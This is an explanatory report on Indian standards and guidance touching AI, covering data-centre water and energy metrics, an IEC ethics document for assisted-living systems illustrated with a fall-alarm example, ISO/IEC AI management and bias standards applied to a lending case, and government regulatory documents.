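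The replies present the February standard as one measure among several, including two energy codes for buildings, from 2017 and 2024. The Rajya Sabha reply also refers to the water ministry's groundwater rules. Construction World's *Water Consumption by Data Centres in the Country* identifies the notification behind those rules as S.O. 3289(E) of September 2020, amended in March 2023.

The government described these measures as a framework for electricity, cooling, carbon and water. That overstates the role of the BIS standards, which are voluntary and set no limits. Neither news report gives a national average PUE or WUE, or says how many sites measure them.

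The replies also list "adiabatic cooling" among the advanced technologies operators are adopting, and link these technologies to lower power and water use. Adiabatic systems cool air by evaporating water, so they save electricity partly by using water. They may use less water than a conventional cooling tower, but a member of parliament could reasonably have asked how much less.

### Which figures to ask for

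A company that rents space, a city's water authority and a grid planner need different figures from the same site.

| Who is asking | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Buyer | CER, PUE, WUE and CUE for the same 12 months; IT energy; PUE category; carbon factor and renewable contracts |
| City water authority | Litres per year, per month and on the peak day; source of the water; amounts evaporated and discharged; plan for a drought |
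| Grid planner | Peak demand in MW; hourly load for a full year; cooling load on the hottest afternoon; timing of renewable supply; backup generation |

Three of the ratios divide by IT energy, so a buyer can multiply them by the energy its own servers use. A customer whose servers use 2,000 MWh a year at the dry-cooled site is responsible for 2,650 MWh of electricity (2,000 MWh times the PUE) and about 1,900 tonnes of CO2 (2,000 MWh times the CUE). With evaporative towers, it would be responsible for 2,390 MWh, 1,740 tonnes and 3 million litres of water. The buyer can then decide whether saving water matters more than saving electricity and carbon. It should also ask how busy its servers are, since none of these ratios would show whether half of them were idle.

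A ratio is of limited use to the water authority, because a very large site with a good WUE can still take more water than the city can spare. Visakhapatnam gets 400 million litres a day against a demand of 480 million, according to state figures in Business Standard. If the 1 GW data centre planned there used water at the Uptime rate, it would need 70 million litres a day, over a sixth of the city's supply. Google says the site will be air-cooled and use about as much water as an office of similar size. The authority should get Google to commit to a daily maximum in litres.

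The exact source of the water also needs checking. The official quoted by Business Standard said that data centres in Visakhapatnam would mostly use wastewater, treated sewage or desalinated seawater, but also that their total industrial demand would come from allocations of diverted river water. Both statements may be true of different sites or stages, but they have different consequences for the city. In Hindustan Times' *Water proximity must guide data centre projects* (2026), TERI's director of water resources wants projects in dry regions judged by what the river basin can support as well as by what each project needs. That requires an authority to add up the peak demand of every site that draws on the same basin.

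A grid planner needs to know how many megawatts a data centre will draw at particular hours. An annual PUE of 1.325 can't show whether the Chennai site will need 6 MW or 6.5 MW on a May afternoon. A high REF doesn't help much either. Tripathi and colleagues found that data centres typically ask the local electricity company for a connection that covers their full demand, even if they buy some of their power directly from wind and solar farms. The company then has to keep capacity ready for a windless evening, and may have to recover the cost from its other customers.

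## How to apply the AI ethics standard to assisted living

The AI ethics document that India adopted in February, IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023, is for people who design or run active assisted living (AAL) systems, such as fall alarms, medicine reminders and door sensors for people with dementia. A design team can get the most out of it by deciding how to handle each topic before launch and writing down why, since the document is not a pass-or-fail test.

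Several bodies had already published principles for AI, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and an expert group of the European Commission. IEC's *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) examines whether these principles are enough for people who receive care. It also aims to provide guidelines "that can be used as checklists" when companies design and introduce AAL systems.

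Care differs from most uses of AI because the user may gradually lose the ability to judge the system. A woman who understands her fall alarm when she installs it at 72 may still be living with it at 86, when she no longer understands it. Yamada, who led Japan's delegation, gave this in *Development of SRD 63416* as a reason for a separate document, which the committee was still drafting. He thought the general principles were necessary but incomplete, and wanted guidance on whom to ask for consent, how to balance safety against autonomy, and how to stop several systems in one home from working against each other.

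### What the document contains

The catalogue entry from the German publisher VDE Verlag, *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI)*, lists the text as 25 pages long. A free preview covers the first nine pages, and only the contents page is public for the rest.

| Part | Pages | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | 6–7 | Full text |
| Key requirements for trustworthy AI | 7–9 | Full text |
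| Levels of assistance | 9–10 | Levels 0 to 2 |
| The changing condition of the person | 10 | Heading only |
| Five areas of use: health and wellness, daily activities at home, social interaction, mobility, chronic conditions | 11–17 | Headings only |
| Key requirements for AAL systems, with a summary table | 18 | Headings only |
| Technical, operational and governance considerations | 19–23 | Headings only |
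| Related standards, initiatives and national strategies | 23–24 | Headings only |

The five areas of use take up about seven pages, more than any other part, so a team that wants the detailed advice has to buy the text.

The standard's key requirements fall into three groups. The first, lawful AI, gets a single line because the later discussion assumes that every system is lawful. A company in India therefore has to look elsewhere for data protection law and the law on making decisions for adults who can't make their own. The second group is ethical and covers autonomy, dignity, fairness, privacy and well-being. The third is technical and covers reliability and safety, human oversight, transparency and accountability.

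Some of these requirements are stricter than the word "considerations" suggests. A few sentences use "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO and IEC documents, whereas "should" marks a recommendation. One of these sentences requires "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". A fall detector based on a neural network can't easily provide one, since it turns thousands of sensor readings into a single score. The company can save the readings, the score and the threshold for each alarm. An auditor could then reconstruct what happened, but not fully explain why the network gave that score.

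The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) handled the document through LITD 35, its committee on active assisted living (AAL). Two reviewers, N. Kishor Narang and Charudatta Jadhav, recommended adopting it, according to BIS's *Published IEC Standards in SyC AAL*. BIS accepted public comments until 19 May 2025 on its draft, *Ethical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which left out the technical text.

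India was a participating member of the international committee, but the adopted text has no Indian additions. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *14th meeting of Active Assisted Living Sectional Committee, LITD 35* (2024), the committee set up a working group to report on active assisted living in India and postponed collecting Indian use cases. There is also little foreign experience to draw on. The OECD's catalogue entry for the document, *Ethical considerations of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists no use cases.

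### The architecture standards behind it

The ethics document refers to the two AAL architecture standards that India adopted on the same day, IS/IEC 63240-1 : 2024 and IS/IEC 63240-2 : 2020. A design team can use them to trace who receives what information about the person.

Part 1, IEC's *Active assisted living (AAL) reference architecture and architecture model* (2024), names the components of a system. In a fall alarm, the device is the sensor, and the gateway is a box in the hall that connects it to the internet. A backend system collects data from many homes, and an application shows the alarm to a nurse. The standard's diagrams include versions with the computing in the home, at the edge of the network (close to the home) or in the cloud. The choice affects privacy, because a box that analyses the sensor data in the home can send out one line, such as "possible fall, kitchen, 14:05",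 while analysis in the cloud requires sending a recording of the kitchen out of the house.

Part 2 of IEC (2020) arranges use cases by the level of help a person needs and by system component. Separate layers cover the people and organisations involved, the information they exchange and the business model. A team that fills in the layers for a fall alarm might find that the firm maintaining the gateway can tell when the resident is out.

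The third supporting text is a collection of use cases, which India has in its 2020 edition. A later amendment, IEC's *Active assisted living (AAL) use cases* (2022), lists 54 use cases and rates the criticality of each as minor, moderate or major. The ratings do little to distinguish the use cases, since 36 are rated "major", including a calendar service. The amendment's blank template is more useful. A design team could use it as its record, since it has fields for the level of help, the people and organisations involved, legal issues, and data security and privacy. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the Indian version of the amendment was at the printing stage on 17 February 2026, but it was not among the standards established the next day.

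### Describing the person and settling consent

The procedure below has six steps: describe the person, settle consent, limit the sensing, set error targets, arrange the human response, and review. The steps draw on topics in the public text and Yamada's talk, but IEC does not prescribe this order. The example follows an invented user, Mrs Joshi, who is 78 and lives alone in Pune. Her son lives in Bengaluru, and a home help comes every morning.

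The team should first describe Mrs Joshi and the help she needs. On IEC's scale, people at level 0 live independently with minimal help. People at level 1 need some help from time to time, those at level 2 need help with more complex tasks, such as cooking, travel, money and medicines, and those at level 3 need help with basic activities, such as bathing, dressing and eating. Mrs Joshi is at level 1. The team should also write down what her level doesn't capture: she is a little deaf, sits on the floor to pray, and often leaves her phone in another room.

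The second step is to get consent. Yamada saw no difficulty at level 0, where the user can agree. At level 3, he thought it appropriate to ask both the user and a family member or other substitute decision-maker. His slides do not cover levels 1 and 2, where the hard cases are likely to be.

The level is also a poor guide to who can consent, because it combines physical and mental abilities. A man with a spinal injury may need help with washing and dressing but still understand a privacy notice. A woman with early dementia may dress and cook for herself but forget within an hour that there is a sensor in the room. The team should check whether each person understands this particular system. For example, it could ask Mrs Joshi to explain in her own words what the sensor records, who gets the alarm and how to switch it off.

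She should also set out her wishes now, in case she later can't decide for herself. She might write that her son may keep the alarm running, but that nobody may ever put a camera in her bedroom, so that he has to guess less about what she would want. Her instructions won't cover everything. If she later keeps pulling the sensor off the wall, the company should treat that as an objection and stop to review the system, even if her son's consent is valid.

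Withdrawal needs its own rules. Older people want to be able to pause a smart-home system at will, according to research that *On the Necessity of Multidisciplinarity* reviews. Mrs Joshi should be able to pause the system for two hours while a friend visits, or end the service and have the data deleted. The system could restart by itself after a pause, in case she forgets to turn it back on, but only if she has agreed to that. Somebody should also tell the home help about the sensor, because she is in range of it too.

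### Sensors, errors and the human response

The third step is to choose the least intrusive sensor that can do the job. A pendant with a button records almost nothing, but it works only if Mrs Joshi is wearing it and is conscious. A motion or radar sensor works without her help and doesn't produce a recognisable picture. A camera records the most information, including what she wears and who visits. The team should state for each room what the sensor collects, where the data is analysed and when it is deleted. The bathroom needs particular thought because its floors are hard and wet, and it is the room where people least want a camera.

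In the fourth step, the team sets targets for errors before it sees the test results, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever the product achieves. Useful targets include the share of falls the alarm detects, the number of false alarms per home per month, and the time until a person speaks to the resident. The team should also set targets for particular groups of residents and types of fall, because an alarm could detect 90% of falls overall while missing most of those in which somebody slides slowly from a chair.

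Fairness in assisted living depends partly on testing. In many Indian homes people eat, pray or sleep on the floor. A fall detector trained on households where everyone uses chairs may report a fall whenever Mrs Joshi sits down on the floor to pray. LITD 35 has not yet collected Indian use cases, so each company has to find such problems itself.

The fifth step is to arrange the human response, because a detector is useless if nobody responds to it. Somebody has to answer alarms at night, a neighbour needs a key, and the alarm has to work during a power cut. IEC recommends that people keep the final say over certain important decisions, and breaking down a door is an obvious candidate. But requiring human approval could leave the resident on the floor all night if nobody answers, so the team also has to decide what happens in that case.

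Other systems in the home can interfere with an assisted-living system. Yamada described a health monitor that sends a nurse to the house just as another system, meant to stop a person with dementia from wandering, locks the front door. He proposed that such systems should communicate with each other and fail safely. In this case, an emergency alarm should unlock the door for the nurse. IEC's list of use cases includes a similar accident, in which an automatic laundry-drying system and a shutter system lock somebody out.

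The last step is to review all these decisions as the person's abilities change. Yamada presented a study that divided Japanese men into groups of 19%, 70% and 11% by how they changed with age, so one timetable won't suit everyone. A review every six months would catch slow decline. A fall, a hospital stay or a series of unanswered calls should trigger an earlier one. Abilities can also improve. If Mrs Joshi breaks her hip, she may accept more monitoring for three months, and the company should remove the extra sensors when she is walking again.

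### A fall alarm in 1,000 homes

In this example, with illustrative figures, a company has fall alarms in 1,000 homes, each with one resident. The residents fall 30 times a month in total. The alarms detect 90% of the falls, and each home has one false alarm a month.

The monitoring centre receives 27 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only 1 alarm in 38 is real. In the other three falls, no alarm reaches the centre. At ten minutes per alarm, nurses spend 171 hours a month responding, of which 4.5 hours are for people who have fallen. A nurse who has just dealt with 40 false alarms in a row may well be slower to answer the next one.

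The company could change the design in several ways. The effects in the table are assumptions, chosen to show the direction of each change.

| Design | Falls reported | Falls not reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 27 | 3 | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| Less sensitive alarm | 24 | 6 | 200 | 10.7% |
| Camera always on | 29 | 1 | 200 | 12.7% |
| Camera on only after an alarm | 26 | 4 | 200 | 11.5% |
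| Resident can cancel the alarm | 25 | 5 | 100 | 20.0% |

Making the alarm less sensitive costs nothing and removes 800 false alarms, but the alarm then misses three more people who fall each month, or 36 a year. *Health Consequences of Falls among Older Adults in India* (Biswas, Adebusoye and Chattopadhyay, 2023) pooled earlier studies and found fractures in 12.5% of older people who fell. At that rate, four or five of the 36 would have a broken bone. The more sensitive alarm could have brought them help sooner, though it wouldn't have prevented the fractures.

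Always-on cameras detect falls best in this table, but they film 1,000 people all month to find two more falls than the original alarm did. Residents might accept this more readily if the box in the hall analysed the pictures and deleted them immediately, although they would have to trust the company to do so. A compromise is a camera that switches on only after another sensor raises an alarm, which records about 1,000 short clips a month instead of 1,000 homes around the clock. However, it can't find falls that the first sensor missed, and in this example the check wrongly dismisses one real fall.

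The last design plays the question "Are you all right?" and gives the resident a minute to cancel the alarm. This respects autonomy better than the others, because a resident who has slipped but feels fine can decline a nurse. It also removes 90% of the false alarms without another sensor. The risk is that two of the people who cancel need help. One may be embarrassed, and the other may have dementia and answer "yes" out of habit.

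The company doesn't need the same design in every home. The question would suit Mrs Joshi today if it is loud enough. If she developed dementia, the company could use the review step to remove the option to cancel or, if she had agreed in advance, to add a camera that switches on after an alarm.

### What studies of real systems have found

The example's 30 falls a month, or 360 a year per 1,000 people, are realistic by international standards but may be high for India. *Burden and Correlates of Falls among Rural Elders of South India* reports rates around the world of 224 to 809 falls per 1,000 people a year. *Association between daily activities and fall in older adults* (Nagarkar and Kulkarni, 2022) used a national survey of 31,477 Indians aged 60 and over, who reported 6,352 falls in two years, or about 8 a month per 1,000 people. At that rate, the original alarm would produce about 130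 alarms for each real one.

The survey probably misses some falls, because people forget them over two years. Customers of an alarm service are also likely to fall more often than average. *Visual impairment and falls among older adults and elderly* found that 28% of women and 13% of men reported a fall among middle-aged and older Indians living alone. Other Indian estimates vary widely. The review *Risk factors for falls among older adults in India* cites a pooled figure of 31%, while a study in northern India found that 52% had fallen in the past year. A company should therefore count the falls in a pilot before it sets its targets.

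The 90% detection rate looks optimistic. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* tested a camera-based system on people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions over 267 observation days. Of the 74 falls analysed, the AI detected 39 (53%), while the facility's usual reporting caught 21 (28%).

About 45% of the AI's alarms were real, compared with 2.6% in the example, mainly because the participants fell so often, about eight times per 30 days of observation. The published percentages imply 47 false alarms, or roughly five per 30 days, which is worse than the one per 30 days in the example. In 1,000 ordinary homes with 30 falls a month in total, the same performance would give about 16 real alarms out of 5,300. The false alarm rate might be lower for people without a movement disorder, but a buyer should not assume that 45% of alarms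 will be real among healthier customers.

After the researchers updated the software partway through, it detected 23 of 34 falls, up from 16 of 40. But false alarms also rose, from about four to between six and seven per 30 days, again calculated from the percentages. The size of the change is uncertain because the numbers are small and several falls came from the same people.

Laboratory results look much better. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* cites a neural network that detected 99.05% of falls and correctly dismissed 99.68% of other movements. But if the detector judged 100 movements a day, the 0.32% error rate on other movements would produce nearly ten false alarms per home per month. The target should therefore be a number of false alarms rather than a percentage.

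One wearable prototype did even better, achieving "100% accuracy" with seven participants and 35 simulated falls, according to *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*. Even if simulated falls were just like real ones, which they are not, 35 successes in a row would be statistically compatible with a detector that misses up to 8% of falls. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on recorded data performed notably worse when they had to work live, and had particular trouble with soft falls.

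Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2025), in *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, reviewed ambient assisted living and smart-home systems and found that non-wearable sensors performed best, either alone or combined with wearable ones. This creates a privacy problem because some of the non-wearable sensors are cameras.

False alarms also happen without AI. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* reports that a Czech emergency service for 216 older people received 4,409 alarms, 4,109 of them from buttons. Of all the alarms, 55% were accidental and only 17% needed any intervention. The service coped, which suggests that a monitoring centre can handle many false alarms if it plans for them.

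There is less evidence that fall detectors improve people's health. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of studies in hospitals and long-term care, found no confirmation that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. This is not very surprising, since the devices react after the person has fallen. The results may be different for people who live alone, because without a detector often nobody would come. Still, a company should advertise quicker help rather than fewer falls unless it has its own evidence.

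Evidence on home fall alarms in India is hard to find. The nearest study, Kulkarni (2022), is about predicting falls. *A Comparative Study of Fall Risk Assessment in Community Dwelling Older Adults* followed 659 people over 60 for a year and compared a sensor-based test with a conventional assessment. About a quarter of them fell. The sensor test rated 27% of the group as high risk, while the conventional assessment rated only 7% that way. A service that offered alarms to everyone at high risk would have about four times as many potential customers if it used the sensor test, so the choice of test is an ethical and commercial decision as well as a technical one.

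Interviews give some idea of what older people think of fall-prevention technology. *Older Adults' Perspectives on Using an AI-Aided Smartphone* (Hu and Chen, 2024) reports that 15 people in Taiwan found an AI-aided fall prevention system helpful, but preferred programmes with human contact and feared that the system would steal information from their phones. For *Older persons' experiences with wearable sensor-based fall risk screening in free-living conditions*, researchers in Sweden interviewed 21 people aged 77 to 81 who had worn a thigh sensor for a week. Some found it uncomplicated and even fun, but the interviews also revealed worries and practical problems. The Taiwanese study excluded people with cognitive impairment, so it can't show how the people with the most difficult consent decisions feel about being monitored.

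### Whether a checklist can settle a conflict between values

Suppose Mrs Joshi now has early dementia and asks her assisted living system to help her go for a walk on a cold day. Yamada used a similar case to illustrate the conflict between autonomy and safety. In his example, the system could either allow the walk without telling the family or refuse it for the person's safety.

A sceptic would say that a checklist is no help here. IEC's requirements include both autonomy and safety, but the public part does not rank them. A company could tick the box for autonomy if its system always opens the door, or the box for safety if it keeps the door shut, and either way tell customers that it had worked through the list. Adding more items wouldn't help, because the list would still lack a judgement about which value matters more in this case.

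A fixed ranking would be worse. If safety always came first, the system would confine anyone unsteady on their feet. If autonomy always came first, it would let a confused man walk out in his nightclothes in January. A checklist is only meant to make the team notice the conflict, and decide who should resolve it, before Mrs Joshi is standing at the door. The team may also find a third option. The system could remind her to take a coat, offer to call a neighbour who likes walking or, as she agreed when she signed up, tell her son if she isn't back within an hour.

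This reply is convincing only if the checklist's questions require answers in words, such as "If she wants to go out and the system rates the walk as risky, what happens, who decided that, and what did she say about it beforehand?" A question like "Does the system respect the user's autonomy?" can be answered by ticking a box.

Because the company has a financial interest in the decision, it should involve older people, carers and a doctor. In the fall example, the less sensitive alarm saves about 134 hours of nurses' time a month but leaves three more people lying on the floor without alerting anyone. A checklist can't settle how to weigh the time saved against the missed falls, so the company has to choose, and it should tell its customers how many falls it expects to miss.

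## What to use for AI systems outside assisted living

IEC SRD 63416 covers only assisted living, so the maker of a hiring, lending or court tool can set it aside. India has adopted more than thirty other AI standards, and several of them cover such tools. The most useful are ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI across an organisation, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk, and two documents on bias. All of these standards are voluntary, and so is most of the government's guidance on AI, although binding rules apply in some sectors and to security incidents.

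### What India has adopted, and when

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) has had a committee for AI, LITD 30, since 2018. On 25 May 2026, BIS listed 32 published standards from this committee, on subjects from data quality to the environmental effects of AI. The list gives no adoption dates, but other BIS papers narrow them down.

| Indian Standard | Subject | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| IS/ISO/IEC TR 24368 : 2022 | Ethical and societal concerns | 1 June 2023 |
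| IS/ISO/IEC 23894 : 2023 | Risk management | By June 2025 |
| IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023 | AI management system | Between August 2024 and June 2025 |
| IS/ISO/IEC TR 24027 : 2021 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions | Between December 2025 and May 2026 |
| IS/ISO/IEC TS 12791 : 2024 | Treatment of unwanted bias in machine learning | Between December 2025 and May 2026 |
| IS/ISO/IEC 42005 : 2025 | Impact assessment | By May 2026 |
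| IS/ISO/IEC 42006 : 2025 | Requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems | By May 2026 |

The June 2025 dates come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes 42001 and 23894 as published. LITD 30 decided in May 2024 to finalise the draft of 42001 (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), and the Bureau's electronics department asked in August for approval to adopt it (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). Approval is supposed to come last but, oddly, the minutes in the Bureau's *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) show that the committee agreed its answers to the public comments only on 3 September.

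The report on bias took longest. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) first asked for comments on it in February 2022, in *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2022), and again in September 2025, in a draft with the same title (2025) and a deadline of 30 November. BIS also circulated the second bias document, *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TS 12791* (2025), in September 2025.

The Bureau of Indian Standards keeps records of standards published after 1 October 2025 on a new portal, so the bias documents and the older standards are on different portals. The old portal's subject categories are unreliable. For example, it lists TR 24368, *Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns*, under "Batteries and cells".

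### Whether the February document was the first on AI ethics

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) established TR 24368, which covers AI ethics in general, more than two and a half years before the February 2026 document. Moona (2023), in *Approval of Draft Indian Standards for Adoption for LITD 01 and 30*, approved the draft on 22 May 2023, and BIS (2023) notified it on 5 June. Indian Infrastructure was therefore wrong to write that India had notified standards for the ethical use of AI "for the first time".

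Indian AI standards had made the news before February 2026. In *New BIS norms for AI, finance, infra*, Kumar (2025) reported on 10 December that BIS had notified 12 standards in one round, and called the AI ones the most significant.

At most, the February document on assisted living was India's first AI ethics standard for one particular use. It contains a few sentences with "shall", while TR 24368 is a technical report and only provides information. But 42001 also sets requirements, partly to ensure that organisations use AI responsibly, and India had adopted it by June 2025.

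### What each document has a team do

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation rather than the product. It requires a company to write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. ISO/IEC 23894 explains in more detail how to identify AI risks, judge them and decide what to do about them, preferably within the company's existing risk process.

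TR 24368, ISO's *Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022), is background reading and does not advocate any specific set of values. Teams can use it to find questions they had not thought of, but they will have to answer those questions themselves.

The two bias documents are closer to engineering. According to a Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) letter inviting comments, TR 24027 has methods to measure and treat bias at every stage of a system's life. TS 12791 concentrates on ways to reduce bias in two machine learning tasks, classification and regression. Classification sorts things into categories, such as job applicants into "interview" and "reject". Regression predicts a number, such as how much a borrower can repay. A tool that summarises court cases does neither, so its maker would get more from TR 24027.

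India also has a fairness standard from outside BIS. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the telecom department's technical arm, published *Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems* in 2023 as TEC 57050. The method is to assess the risk of bias, choose fairness measures and their thresholds, and then test the system against them. It is not limited to telecom. It is designed for models that learn from labelled examples in tables, which include most credit scoring and much hiring software, but not chatbots.

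| Document | What the team ends up with | Can it lead to a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A working management system | Yes, for the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | A list of risks, with a decision on each | No, it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | A list of ethical questions | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 and TS 12791 | Bias measurements and remedies | Not normally |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | A written assessment of the effects on people | No, it is guidance |
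| TEC 57050 | A fairness rating for one system | Yes, by self-certification or independent audit |

BIS does not seem to be certifying anyone yet. Its records for 42001 (*Artificial Intelligence- Management System*) and 23894 (*Guidance on Risk Management*) show no licences. Private auditors do offer certificates under the international number. In June 2026, for example, an IT company in Coimbatore announced that the German firm TÜV SÜD had audited its AI practice against ISO/IEC 42001. A company with such a certificate should advertise it under the ISO/IEC number, since the BIS Act restricts public claims of conformity to an Indian Standard. A customer should ask which parts of the company the certificate covers and whether the auditor meets 42006.

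### A lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to approve small loans. In one month 900 men and 900 women apply, and the model approves 540 men (60%) and 405 women (45%).

A fairness test starts by dividing one rate by the other: 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Testers often want a ratio of at least 0.8. This rule of thumb comes from American hiring guidelines and has no legal force in India. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve 27 more women, raising their approval rate to 48%.

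The test should also show whether the gap could be due to chance. With 900 people in each group, that is very unlikely. If the model had instead approved 24 of 40 men and 18 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance nearly one time in five.

Now suppose the lender splits the applicants by income:

| | Men approved | Women approved |
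|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 450 of 600 (75%) | 225 of 300 (75%) |
| Lower income | 90 of 300 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| All | 540 of 900 (60%) | 405 of 900 (45%) |

The ratio is exactly 1.0 within each income band, so the whole gap arises because more of the women have lower incomes. Since the same model fails one reasonable test and passes another, the lender should choose its measures before seeing the results.

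Neither number is enough to determine whether the model is fair. If women on lower incomes repay as reliably as men on higher ones, the model is rejecting good customers. The lender can't easily find out, because it never sees whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of them and track who repays, at the cost of some bad loans.

In a risk assessment under 23894, the lender starts from the 0.75 and works out who could be harmed, how badly, and what to do about it. If the model had approved women at the men's rate, 135 more would have got a loan that month. The lender might face complaints and may be losing business. It could keep the model and record its reasons, have staff review the lower-income rejections, or replace the income band with records of rent and bill payments.

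Suppose the lender tries using the payment records, and approval rates change to 58% for men and 51% for women. The ratio of women's rate to men's rises to 0.88, and the lender makes 981 loans instead of 945. The assessment then also has to cover the new risks, since defaults may go up and the lender now holds more private information about its customers. Someone with the authority decides whether the change is worth it and writes down why.

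A management system under 42001 makes sure that the lender repeats these steps next quarter. It sets out who runs the test, what ratio triggers a review, who can stop the model, and when the lender must check that its fix still works. Without such a system, the test might depend on one analyst and end when she changes jobs.

An auditor would look for records of these decisions, but would not necessarily object if a lender approved women at 0.75 times the rate for men, because 42001 sets no minimum ratio. The lender could still hold a valid certificate, provided it had noticed the gap and dealt with it under its own rules. A bank that buys a credit model should therefore ask for the test results, the size of each group and the thresholds, whether or not the supplier is certified.

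### Government guidance and its legal force

The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, gives the legal status of each government document up to 1 July 2026. The broadest is the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry (MeitY) issued on 5 November 2025. They set out principles and propose new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" tools, meaning legal requirements that technology helps to carry out. The guidelines are advisory, so companies are not legally required to follow them.

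| Document | Whom it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Anyone developing or using AI | Advisory |
| Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI report, August 2025 | Banks and other lenders | Guidance |
| Competition Commission's note on self-audits, March 2026 | Companies that deploy AI | Advisory |
| Securities regulator's amendments, February 2025 | Market intermediaries, stock exchanges, depositories | In force |

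The securities rules are binding and make a regulated firm responsible for every consequence of the AI output it relies on, including output from a tool it bought. The Reserve Bank's report makes 26 recommendations for the financial sector, including on fairness and explainability, but it does not bind lenders in this way. A company that sells credit models should still read it, because the Reserve Bank regulates its customers.

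There is less guidance for hiring and court tools. The Competition Commission recommends that companies disclose AI's role in ranking people and deciding who is eligible, which would cover a hiring filter. But its note is about competition between businesses, so it offers little to a rejected applicant. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy for the state's district judiciary that limits judges and staff to approved AI tools and forbids them to let AI decide a case. A company selling to courts elsewhere should ask the relevant High Court for its rules.

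Some of this advice may gain legal force. In March 2026 MeitY proposed requiring online intermediaries, such as platforms that carry other people's content, to comply with its written advisories and guidelines. An intermediary that did not comply could lose its protection from liability for what users post. The proposal was still a draft in July. It could affect a job site that carries employers' advertisements, but a bank does not become an intermediary by scoring its own customers.

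### CERT-In's audit guidelines

On 4 November 2026 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, published guidelines for AI security audits that cover far more than hacking. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), organisations in every sector must classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The classification depends on how serious an incident could be, how independently the system makes decisions, how sensitive and extensive the data is, and whether the damage is reversible. The depth, frequency and independence of the audits are linked to the risk level.

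The audit covers nine domains at every tier, including data quality, explainability, and bias and fairness. Organisations must also keep logs for 180 days and report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines are worded as a legal duty, but they do not state their legal basis, when they take effect or what happens to those who ignore them, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out. They make no exceptions for start-ups or small firms with high-risk or critical systems.

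Not everything in them is optional. CERT-In's directions of April 2022, which have a basis in the Information Technology Act, already require organisations to report certain cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days. A company should treat those two duties as binding. The risk tiers and the nine-domain audit have an uncertain legal basis.

For the lender in the example, a ratio of 0.75 in a routine test is not a security incident, so the six-hour limit does not apply. It would apply if the lender found that someone had tampered with the training data. A model that uses people's financial records to reject them without human review would probably fall into the high tier.

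### The promised regulation paper

On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. The paper was to cover safety and security, skills, inclusion and limiting harm, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Earlier in the year the government had said a law covering all sectors was not yet needed.

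The paper had not appeared by 6 December, so we cannot know whether it will refer to 42001 or any other standard. The reports of Vaishnaw's announcement do not mention standards. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) gives the ministry's explanation for the delay in its headline.

His October remarks suggest two ways standards could matter more. He said industry would have to do most of the regulating itself, and companies that regulate themselves need something to measure themselves against. He also said only companies on an approved list would be able to bid for AI projects from central and state government departments. If joining that list required a 42001 certificate, suppliers to the government would have to get one. Neither step has been announced, so a company that wants a certificate only for this reason might do better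 to wait.

### Whether voluntary standards change what companies do

Good studies of what 42001 changes inside a company are hard to find. A certificate shows that an auditor was satisfied, but the companies that apply for one may already have been well organised. The better evidence from 2025 is about large AI developers' promises, which are voluntary, as standards are.

The best evidence that promises work comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading developers agreed to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks. Only three companies had done so beforehand. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The promise was specific and had a deadline, and outsiders could easily see who had kept it. But some of the other companies might have published a policy anyway, and writing a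 policy is easier than following it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, is less encouraging. They scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight commitments from 2023. The best company scored 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting the files that contain their models, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, so the scores probably understate what companies do, but customers can't rely on safeguards they can't see.

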